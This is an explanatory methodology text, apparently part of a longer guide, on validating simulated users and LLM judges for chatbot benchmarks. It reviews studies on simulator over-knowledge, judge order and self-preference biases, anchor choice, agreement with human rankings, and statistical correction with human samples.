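Real users responded mostly to whether the assistant agreed with them, while Luna responded mostly to whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant endorsed part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, but Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. In a sample of 20 endorsements that Luna disputed, Luna corrected the user's own claim in 10, and no real user did.

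This finding matters more for graded answers than the stance gap does. When the assistant was wrong, pushback rose by about 5 points among real users and by 28 to 42 points with Luna. A builder who tests Luna with right and wrong answers might therefore find that it reacts far too strongly to errors, even though it reacts too weakly to disagreement. Effect fidelity is specific to one kind of change in the answer, so a simulator that passes for one change may fail for another.

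To make Luna react more like real users, Huang first showed it three real replies from similar conversations in which the assistant had taken the same stance. This lowered Luna's overall pushback rate to about 24%, closer to that of real users, but it still pushed back about equally often after challenges and endorsements. Three randomly chosen replies worked just as well, so the examples seem to have taught Luna how often users push back but not when they do it.

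The other fix told Luna to use only knowledge that the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. On 360 conversations, the difference between Luna's two rates rose to 12 points, close to the real users' 10. Most of the change came from Luna pushing back less often when the assistant endorsed a wrong claim, with the rate falling from 56.6% to 41.3%. Pushback after wrong challenges barely changed, from 53.7% to 52.0%, so Luna had stopped correcting some of its own claims but was still checking the assistant's facts. The prompt also named the behaviour being tested, so Luna may have just followed an instruction.

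Users who received challenges may differ from those who received endorsements, because nobody assigned the two at random. Huang also selected the two groups in different ways. Within the largest batch selected in a single way, the gap is −0.08, and its interval barely excludes zero. The real rate of 20.5% applies only to clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, it was 8% to 10%.

Models also did all the labelling. One alternative judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, put the gap at +0.02 on 100 conversations. The main judge of correctness belongs to the same model family as Luna, so its "wrong" labels partly reflect what that family has learned. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged about 150 challenges, Luna's pushback still doubled when the assistant was wrong, from 25% to 50%, but real users' pushback also nearly doubled, from 14% to 27%. The evidence is strong enough to show that each simulator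 should be tested individually, but too weak to rank them.

### Simulators that know too much

One likely reason for Luna's behaviour is that a model can't easily set aside what it knows. It may object to an error that the real user wouldn't have noticed, as with the sugar in the sourdough answer.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, measured excess knowledge on reading tests, which have clear right and wrong answers. They collected 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged about 8 to 11, and asked six models to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 who may not always be correct. The pupils got 68.7% right, and the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. More capable models were worse simulators, with GPT-5.4 scoring 97.4% and GPT-4o-mini 95.8%.

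Limiting what the model could see worked better than telling it to act young. In one version, the model read a text, wrote down at most four facts, and then answered from those facts without the text. For Llama 3.3 70B, this reduced the gap between its score and the pupils' average from 27.9 to 3.7 points.

But the model and the pupils still missed different questions. The correlation between the model's success rate on each question and the pupils' was 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of pupils. Balog and Bakken also tried changing the model's right answers to wrong ones at random until its average score matched the pupils', and the correlation fell to nearly zero. Similarly, if a benchmark builder corrected a simulated user's complaint rate by deleting complaints at random, the remaining complaints would be no more likely to fall on the answers that real people complain about.

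Simulated users can also reveal knowledge through their choice of words. In *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026), eight models wrote 77,004 search queries based on short stories about why someone was searching. In one story, a friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a model asked about prion disease and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob, terms the searcher would probably learn only from the results.

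The researchers flagged terms that were prominent in the relevant documents but missing from the story and not used by any human searcher. With an ordinary prompt, 33.5% of the model's queries contained at least one flagged term. Telling the model to avoid unsupported terms reduced this to 20.7%, while generating many queries and keeping only those without flagged terms removed almost all such terms. These figures overstate the problem, since human annotators thought an ordinary searcher would have needed research to know only 45.5% of a sample of flagged terms. Models can't replace these annotators because the models' judgments of what an ordinary searcher would know agreed poorly with people's, even though the models agreed well with one another.

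A similar filter could catch some simulated replies that use knowledge the user shouldn't have. If the baker writes "isn't that just ethyl acetate" when ethyl acetate appears in neither the question nor the answer, the builder can discard the reply and generate another. The filter can't catch a reply like "are you sure about the sugar?", which uses only ordinary words but depends on knowing that the answer is wrong about the sugar.

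### Customers who stay interested

Knowing too much makes simulated users too critical, but in sales conversations they can be too interested. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between a Chinese matchmaking service's sales chatbot and parents looking for a partner for their child, 793 of which ended in a payment. At up to three points in each of 374 conversations, a simulator read the real conversation so far and wrote the parent's next message. A language model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

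Parents who never paid resisted in 25.1% of their real messages, but in only 13.5% of the messages the simulator wrote for them. Simulated parents weighed up the offer in 40.1% of their messages, compared with 21.9% of the real ones. For example, one real parent wrote "Busy" where the simulated parent asked "How much?"

On average, simulated messages scored 0.40 too high for parents who didn't buy and 0.09 too high for those who did. After Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient, the scores were 0.10 too high for non-buyers and 0.19 too low for buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction mostly moved the error from one group to the other.

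That conclusion is doubtful because it depends on sorting parents by what they did later. Suppose that after the same conversation, half of all parents write "busy" and never buy, while the other half ask the price and buy. Even a perfect simulator has no information about which group a parent belongs to, so it should write each message half the time. On average, it would then seem more interested than the non-buyers and less interested than the buyers, which is the pattern Chen found. The instruction may have worked better than it seems. A builder should sort cases by something that comes before the reply, such as the quality of the answer, rather than by what the user did afterwards.

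Another of Chen's comparisons avoids this problem by sorting replies by what the chatbot had just done. After a neutral question, real parents weighed up the offer in 3.5% of messages and simulated parents in 4.7%. After a sales pitch, the figures were 45.3% and 75.2%. The pitch thus raised that share by about 42 points among real parents and 70 among simulated ones, so a chatbot tuned on simulated parents would end up pitching too much.

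Chen tested only points where the real parent replied, so the study measures reluctance among people who were still talking. Despite the paper's title, it doesn't measure how often customers leave.

### Different answers can imply different people

The comparison between good and bad answers also assumes that the same person reads both. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that this assumption often fails with simulated users. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. The model may write as a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, and as someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. If the less active man is more satisfied, his coach may have been better or he may have been easier to please.

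A real experiment averages reactions over one fixed population. If Y is the reaction, a the answer and x a kind of person, the average is

Σ E[Y | a, x] P(x).

A simulator fills in whatever kind of person the conversation suggests, so its average is

Σ E[Y | a, x] P(x | a).

Suppose beginners complain about 10% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, while experienced bakers complain about 30% and 60%. With equal numbers of beginners and experienced bakers, a bad answer raises the complaint rate from 20% to 40%. If the good answer leads the model to write as a beginner and the bad one as an experienced baker, the rate rises from 10% to 60%, so the effect looks like 50 percentage points instead of 20, two and a half times as large.

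Lin and colleagues detect this by asking simulated users about things the assistant couldn't have changed. In one experiment, an assistant praised or criticised a book, and the simulated users then gave their race, citizenship and politics in separate branches of the conversation. For most models, the answers depended on whether the assistant had praised or criticised the book.

The researchers then added details to each persona, a few at a time, to keep the simulated person the same in both conditions. In some tests, general details such as region and income made the drift worse at first. Details related to the topic usually reduced it, although one model hardly improved. The measured effect of the assistant's attitude changed over the first few rounds and then settled. The researchers had no real users to compare it with, so the settled value could still be wrong.

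In the running example, the builder can ask the simulated user after each of the four answers how long they have been baking. If those who read grade 1 answers claim more experience, the model is changing the person when only the answer should change. The builder can fix this by deciding the baker's experience from the question alone and adding it to the description that all four simulations share.

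### Checking a simulator on systems whose order is known

Many builders have no record of how real users reacted to good and bad answers. *An Exploration of Tester-based Evaluation of User Simulators* (Labhishetty and Zhai, 2021) proposed a method for search engines that can work without one. A *tester* is a set of systems with a known pattern of performance, such as a search engine and a deliberately worsened version of it. The builder runs the simulator on all of them and checks whether the simulator's results show that pattern. *Models and Evaluation of User Simulation in Information Retrieval* (Labhishetty, 2023) extended the method to account for how reliable each tester is. *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to dialogue systems of different ability.

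The toolkit *SimEval-IR* (2026) tested simulated searchers on 10 search systems and four datasets. Three simulators that respond to the relevance of the results ordered at least about 40 of the 45 pairs of systems correctly on every dataset. A simulator that used only a result's position on the page did no better than chance on three of the four. Measures of the simulators' realism predicted how well they ordered the systems only modestly. Across 48 cases, the strongest correlation was 0.43 in absolute value, although it reached 0.75 on one dataset alone.

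Balog and Zhai describe such tests as necessary but "far from sufficient". Their main weakness is that they check the direction of an effect but not its size. Simulator B, which complains about 40% of bad answers and no good ones, would order every pair of systems correctly.

Before the builder uses the intended grades to test the simulator, people need to check that the answers with higher grades are actually better. Answers with deliberately added faults are safer to use, and they can also show whether the simulator knows more than the asker would. The builder can prepare one set with faults the asker could notice, such as ignoring the question, and another with faults the asker probably couldn't, such as the wrong feeding ratio. Complaints should be more common after the first set than after good answers, but hardly more common after the second. If the simulator complains equally about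 both sets, it is reacting to errors that a real asker would probably miss.

### A procedure for the running example

Nobody has yet combined the strengths of these studies by giving people good or bad answers to their own everyday questions at random and comparing their reactions with a simulator's. A builder can come close in six steps:

1. **Choose the change that matters.** For a satisfaction estimator, this is the difference between grade 1 and grade 4 answers. For a test of whether chatbots give in under pressure, it is whether the assistant agrees with the user.
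2. **Collect real reactions to both kinds of answer.** The best way is to recruit people with questions of their own and send each at random to a strong or a weak chatbot. With 200 people in each group and complaint rates of 10% and 30%, the effect has a margin of error of about 8 points. The cheaper way is to have people grade answers in WildChat without seeing the user's next message, but hard questions tend to get worse answers, so the builder should compare answers to similar questions.
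3. **Run the simulator on the same prefixes.** One judge should label the real and simulated reactions without knowing the source, and people should check a sample. Departures need a category of their own.
4. **Calculate the gap and its margin of error.** With rates near 20% and 500 reactions in each of the four groups, the margin is about 7 points. With 1,000 it is about 5. Several simulated replies per prefix reduce the simulator's share of this uncertainty but not the real users' share.
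5. **Look for the cause.** The builder can compare visible and hidden faults to detect excess knowledge, and ask about the user's experience to detect a change of person.
6. **Test any fix on new conversations.** A new prompt may correct the average and leave the gap as it was, as Huang's examples did. If prompts don't help, the builder can try another model or fine-tune one on real replies, since simulators that used real conversations adapted best in *ConvApparel*.

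Before seeing the results, the builder should decide how large a gap between simulated and real users' reactions is acceptable for the intended use. A simulator that notices every error is acceptable for a recovery test with planted faults, but not for a test of satisfaction estimators.

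## Scoring systems and checking the scores against people

A program can score an LLM judge or a satisfaction estimator by comparing its verdicts with the benchmark's labels. A chatbot is harder to score because it writes new text, and grading hundreds of new answers usually requires an automatic grader. The choice of grader can determine which chatbot scores highest.

### Ways to score a chatbot

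| Method | What the grader does | In the sourdough example |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | picks the better of two answers | compares the new answer with a stored one |
| Direct score | rates one answer on a scale | gives the new answer 7 out of 10 |
| Checklist | answers yes or no to each requirement | checks that the answer says to keep the starter and feed it |
| Simulator's own rating | reports how the simulated user feels | the simulated baker ends up less worried |

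Pairwise comparison can separate answers that would get the same direct score, but it shows only which answer is better, not whether either is good. A checklist shows what went wrong but misses any fault that nobody listed. Checklists suit recovery tests with planted faults because the log of the planted change supplies the main requirement.

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how chatbots handle upset or hostile users, relies on the simulator's own rating. After each chatbot message, the simulator updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the user's trust in the chatbot. Every scenario has a starting value and a realistic target for both. Progress on each is

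(final value − starting value) / (target − starting value),

with a maximum of 1. Movement toward a defined failure gets a negative score in the same way. If negative emotion falls from 75 to 45 and the target is 30, progress is 30/45, or 0.67. If trust rises from 15 to 30 and the target is 45, progress is 0.5. The average is about 0.58.

This takes account of how upset the user was at the start. But the same model generates the user's reactions and scores the conversation, so a simulator that calms down too easily will also give too high a score. The inflated ratings that Zhou and colleagues found make this a real risk. Using a separate judge to score the finished conversation at least removes this direct link.

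### Order, length and style

Judges also make errors. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare pairs of answers to 194 prompts, showing them each pair in both orders. In 55.4% of cases, the judge picked a different winner when the order changed.

A judge that tossed a coin each time would reverse itself in half of the cases, so indecision alone can't explain a higher rate. Gemma 2 reversed itself on 78.8% of pairs. If a judge ignores the content and picks the answer shown first with probability q, its reversal rate is

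q² + (1 − q)²,

and Gemma's rate implies that q is about 0.88.

The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a reversal as a tie. This cancels the advantage of coming first but discards a lot of evidence. At a reversal rate of 55.4%, only 223 of the 500 questions in the running example would produce a winner. A builder whose judge reverses this often should look for a better one.

Li and colleagues tested judges for length bias by padding the worse answer in each pair to about twice its length, and for style bias by rewriting answers in more formal language. A judge passed only if it chose the better answer both before and after the change. On 245 hard pairs, the best and worst of the seven judges were 74 percentage points apart on the length test. This gap exaggerates the usual difference because the researchers had selected pairs that at least one judge got wrong. A builder can run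 the same test by padding 50 of the benchmark's worse answers and counting how many verdicts change.

### Whether judges favour their own family

Developers often worry that a judge will favour answers from its own model family. Comparing the judge's scores for those answers with its scores for others can be misleading, because the answers may differ in quality. By this comparison, the Qwen judge in Awuni and colleagues' study seemed to favour its family by 16 points and the Yi judge showed no bias, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families' and Yi's were the weakest.

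Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of comparisons decided by the Qwen judge and 54.4% of those decided by the others, counting ties as half a win. Yi's won 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Judges tended to favour text they could easily predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This suggests that familiarity contributes to the effect but doesn't prove it.

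Other studies find no such effect. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with people's scores for the same answers, and none of the three model families it tested favoured its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated selections of story requirements, which have no writing style to recognise, and didn't favour their own when rating blind. Telling a judge that a selection was its own raised the score regardless of the actual source, so a benchmark builder should at least hide the source of each answer from the judge.

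The scoring method may explain part of the disagreement. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on instructions that a program can verify, such as avoiding commas. Self-preference was much stronger in pairwise choices than in direct scores or checklists.

Checklists didn't remove the problem, though. On coding tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as to pass unrelated models' failed code. But such errors were rare overall, since GPT-5 judged 97% of all the checks correctly. GPT-5 may also have missed its own mistakes rather than favoured its own code, since a model that could see a mistake might not have made it.

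On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with checklists, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points compared with a majority vote of five judges. Self-preference affected criteria about communication more than criteria about accuracy. In their tests with verifiable instructions, majority votes by judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

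### When one family writes the answers, the replies and the verdicts

A model family's blind spot does the most damage when that family writes the answers, simulates the user and judges the results. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that a sourdough starter needs sugar. It recommends sugar in the grade 4 answer, the simulated user thanks it, and the judge approves, because all three share the same mistake.

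For EIBench, Zhu and colleagues ranked 15 chatbots with two simulators and also had people compare them in pairs. Two of the chatbots ran on the same models as the simulators:

| Chatbot | Rank with Qwen3-Max as simulator | Rank with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as simulator | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |

Each did much better with its own model as the simulated user than with the other simulator or with people.

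The problem gets worse if developers train a chatbot on the simulator's ratings. Zhu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B this way, using Qwen3-Max as the simulator. Its new score would have ranked it second among the original 15 chatbots with that simulator, but tenth with DeepSeek as the simulator. Its score still improved greatly with both, so much of what it learned was useful beyond the simulator it trained with.

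Having written the answers doesn't always help a model judge them. GPT-4o wrote the faulty answers for Li and colleagues but ranked sixth of seven judges on them. Even so, a builder should choose a simulator and a judge from different model families, and the judge should not come from the same family as any chatbot under test. If that is impossible, a panel can leave out any judge from the same family as the chatbot being scored. Models from different families may still make the same mistakes, and only a check against people or a reliable reference would reveal them.

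### Which model to use as the fixed comparison

Comparing every pair of chatbots takes too many comparisons as their number grows, so many benchmarks compare each one with a single fixed model. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found that very strong and very weak models are the worst choices for this role, though benchmark builders often choose them.

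One study used the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0 to test each of 22 models as the fixed model that the others were compared with, then checked how well each ranking matched one based on comparisons between all pairs of models. Models from the middle of the ranking generally worked best, and OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, worked worst. It beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, and when two chatbots both lose to the fixed model, the result doesn't show which of them was better.

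A prompt helps to separate two chatbots only if they get different results against the fixed model. This happened in 45% of cases with o3 and 61% with the smaller o3 Mini. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts a builder would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

| Better chatbot's share of the informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini | Total with o3 |
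|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

The 500 questions in the running example are enough to detect a 60–40 split with either model, but not a 55–45 split. Agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking depended at least as much on the choice of fixed model as on the choice of judge.

"Middle" means the middle of the chatbots under test. In the running example, the stored grade 2 or grade 3 answers could serve as the fixed comparison, as long as current chatbots don't beat them almost every time. A trial with ten questions and a few chatbots is enough to spot a very poor choice of comparison. With only three chatbots, the builder can compare all three pairs using the same number of judgments as comparing each chatbot with the fixed answers.

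### Whether simulated users rank chatbots as people do

A careful scoring procedure can still give results that differ from those people would give. Few builders can check their results against a product's real traffic, as OpenAI did with its forecasts, but several studies have run the same test with both real and simulated users.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine chatbots. In each conversation, the person either solved a maths problem with the chatbot as tutor or wrote a document such as an email or a story with its help, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 10. GPT-4o played the users in new conversations with the same chatbots, and a separately prompted GPT-4o gave the ratings. The table shows rank correlations between the human and GPT-4o ratings for single conversations, for 27 groups (each chatbot at one difficulty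 level or on one type of document), and for whole chatbots.

| Task | Simulator | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | no user profile | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Tutoring | profile of how the user interacts | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Writing | no user profile | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Writing | full profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Simulated ratings are poor at predicting how a person will rate a single conversation, partly because people disagree with each other. When two people used the same chatbot to write about the same topic, their ratings differed by more than one point in 41.9% of cases. Averaging ratings over a group removes much of this noise.

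The low rank correlations for whole chatbots in writing understate how well the simulator agreed with people, because people gave seven of the nine chatbots almost the same average rating, between 8.45 and 8.82. The correlation between the average ratings, rather than their ranks, was 0.93 with full profiles. The simulator can therefore pick out clearly weaker chatbots, but this test doesn't show that it can rank good ones.

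Profiles improved the correlation across the 27 groups in both tasks. Some of that gain may be leakage, as with some of the WildChat profiles, because Dou and colleagues wrote each profile from the conversation that the simulator was supposed to replace. For example, if a bad tutor annoyed someone, the profile may describe that person as irritable.

Some of the error also comes from the grader. GPT-4o's ratings of the real conversations correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for writing across the 27 groups, so even perfect simulated users probably wouldn't have raised the correlations much above that. Simulated users are attractive mainly because they are cheaper. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about 10 cents, while a human one cost $5 to $7.

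EIBench's results suggest caution in using one simulator to validate another. Its two simulators' rankings of chatbots had a correlation of 0.93 with each other, but only 0.82 (Qwen3-Max) and 0.70 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) with people's rankings. These figures exclude chatbots that ran on the simulators' own models, but they depend heavily on two weak Qwen models that came last in all three rankings. Without those two, the correlations calculated from the published ranks are about 0.87, 0.71 and 0.52.

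People ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash first and second, while the simulators ranked them between fourth and tenth. After reading some of the conversations, Zhu and colleagues suggested that people liked how the Gemini models offered to work through the problem with them. Both simulators seem to have given this too little weight, so comparing them with each other could not reveal the error.

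### Whether they predict how often people succeed

A benchmark can rank chatbots correctly but still mispredict how well people do with their help. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning with help from GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They also put the same questions directly to the chatbots.

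On their own, the chatbots differed in accuracy by 25 percentage points. When people used them, the difference shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if people had first tried the question alone. Only 34% of conversations went as an ordinary benchmark assumes, with the user copying the question almost exactly, the chatbot answering and the user accepting the answer. Many people asked a related question or left out a number the chatbot needed. In other cases, people noticed and corrected the chatbot's mistake, especially with the weaker model.

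Chang and colleagues then tested whether simulated users could predict people's accuracy on each question. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the rest.

| Prediction from | Correlation, GPT-4o | Average error, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Prompted simulator | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
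| Fine-tuned simulator | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

The prompted simulator was no better overall than testing the chatbot alone, mainly because it didn't make human mistakes. The fine-tuned simulator reduced the error from testing alone by about a quarter for GPT-4o and by less for Llama, but its predictions were still off by 15 to 17 points on average.

The choice of simulator also affects the agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the customer-service agent in τ-bench's shop tasks and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeated runs with either Claude model varied by about 3 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole 9-point range.

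They then had people from four countries do 18 of the tasks. As in the User-Sim Index study, they measured error as the average gap between the agent's success rates with real and simulated customers, here across six levels of difficulty. Among Americans, the result depended on dialect:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
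| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The difference in success remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. The success rate was 33.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over. A benchmark with one kind of simulated user would hide such differences.

The gaps are probably overstated. Seshadri and colleagues set the difficulty levels from five runs with simulated customers, so when a task had no successes, that was partly due to chance, and its success rate would tend to rise in any new test. This effect can't explain the difference between dialects, because both groups drew from the same tasks.

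Real and simulated conversations also failed for different reasons. In a sample of 45 failures of each kind, the researchers blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the real ones. People misunderstood the task or did only part of it more often than simulated users did. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might not notice that the agent needs to help confused customers.

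### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

People don't have to check every result to correct an automatic score. Suppose a chatbot writes the next turn after each of the 2,000 exchanges in the running example, and the judge calls 80% of the results satisfactory. People then check a random 200. They find that the judge was too generous in 26 cases and too harsh in 4, so its rate on the sample was too high by 22/200, or 11 points. The corrected rate is

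80% − 11% = 69%.

Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. It works regardless of why the judge makes mistakes, but only if the 200 cases are a random sample. If people check only cases that look doubtful, the correction will usually be wrong.

The uncertainty has two parts. The judge's average over 2,000 cases has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000 = 0.00008. For the correction, each checked case counts as −1 if the judge was too generous, +1 if it was too harsh and 0 if it was right. These values have a mean of −0.11 and a variance of 30/200 − 0.11² = 0.138. If all the cases are independent, the standard error is roughly

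√(0.00008 + 0.138/200) ≈ 0.028,

or 2.8 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a standard error of √(0.69 × 0.31 / 200), or 3.3 points. The judge's 2,000 verdicts are therefore worth about 78 extra human labels.

The gain is modest because the judge was wrong in 15% of the checked cases. If it had been too generous in 8 cases and too harsh in 2, the standard error would be 1.8 points. A very poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone, so later versions of the method give an unreliable judge less weight.

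Another approach is to estimate how often the judge approves good results and how often it approves bad ones, then use those rates to correct its scores. With few human labels, the estimated rates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) keeps them within plausible limits calculated from the labelled cases. This can introduce some bias but makes the corrected estimate more stable. Its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to 30% lower than the best alternative when cases were also grouped by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

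The builder needs a separate human-checked sample for each chatbot, because a correction of 11 points for one may be wrong for another, especially if the judge favours one of them or misses faults that one of them tends to repair. The corrected score also reflects the judgments of the people who did the checking, who may disagree with the person who asked the question.

### Why 2,000 exchanges are not 2,000 independent observations

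The 2,000 exchanges come from only 500 questions. A chatbot that knows about sourdough will probably recover well after all four answers about the starter, so the fourth result adds less information than a result on a new question would. If results for the same question have a correlation of ρ, four exchanges per question are worth about

2,000 / (1 + 3ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, that is about 1,050, and the standard error of the judge's 80% rises from 0.9 to 1.2 points. Writing ten simulated replies to each answer would produce 20,000 exchanges, but still from 500 questions.

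A builder can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole questions, a form of the method known as the *bootstrap*:

1. Draw 500 questions at random from the 500, allowing repeats.
2. For each question drawn, keep all of its exchanges and any human labels.
3. Recalculate the score, including the correction.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

Awuni and colleagues resampled by prompt in this way. When comparing two chatbots, the builder should use the same resampled questions for both and record the difference between their scores each time, because a hard question tends to lower both. The 3,000 answer pairs for testing judges should also be resampled by question, since each question supplies six of them. For the human check, it is best to use one randomly chosen exchange from each of 200 different questions.

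To measure how much the result depends on the simulator, the builder has to repeat the test with at least two or three simulators, preferably from different families, because resampling questions can't show this. The builder shouldn't pool the results as if they came from extra questions. It is clearer to give each simulator's score with its own interval, followed by the range. For Seshadri and colleagues' agent, the range would be 67.0% to 75.9% across four simulators, with an average of 70.5%.

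A builder comparing chatbots should report the difference in their scores under each simulator. If one chatbot leads by 3 points with two simulators and trails by 2 with a third, it is unclear from the benchmark which is better. Similar differences across simulators are only mildly reassuring, because EIBench's simulators agreed closely with each other but differed from people.

### What the documentation should state

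Someone who reads a score needs enough detail to repeat the test and to judge whether the score applies to their own users. For a benchmark like the running example, the documentation should cover at least the following:

| Part | What to state |
|---|---|
| Purpose | which kind of system the benchmark tests and which uses it doesn't suit |
| Questions | source, dates and languages; the number removed by each filter; how the 500 were chosen; whether they were already public |
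| Answers | the model and prompt behind each grade; the log of planted faults; the share of pairs in which people disagreed with the intended order |
| Replies | the simulator's version, settings and prompt; everything it could see; how often it left or complained compared with real users; how its reactions to good and bad answers compared with theirs |
| Scoring | the judge's version and prompt; how often it reversed itself when the order changed; the fixed comparison model and its share of informative prompts |
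| Model families | which family wrote the answers, the replies and the verdicts, and which chatbots under test belong to the same families |
| Human checks | who checked, how many cases, how the cases were chosen and how often the checkers agreed |
| Uncertainty | intervals from resampling by question, and results for each simulator |

The builder should publish the raw score beside the corrected one. In the worked example, the entry could read: "69% satisfactory after correction (95% interval 64% to 74%); the judge's uncorrected figure was 80%; people checked 200 of 2,000 cases." The real interval should come from resampling by question. If the simulator or judge changes version, the builder should rerun the older chatbots before comparing their scores with new ones.
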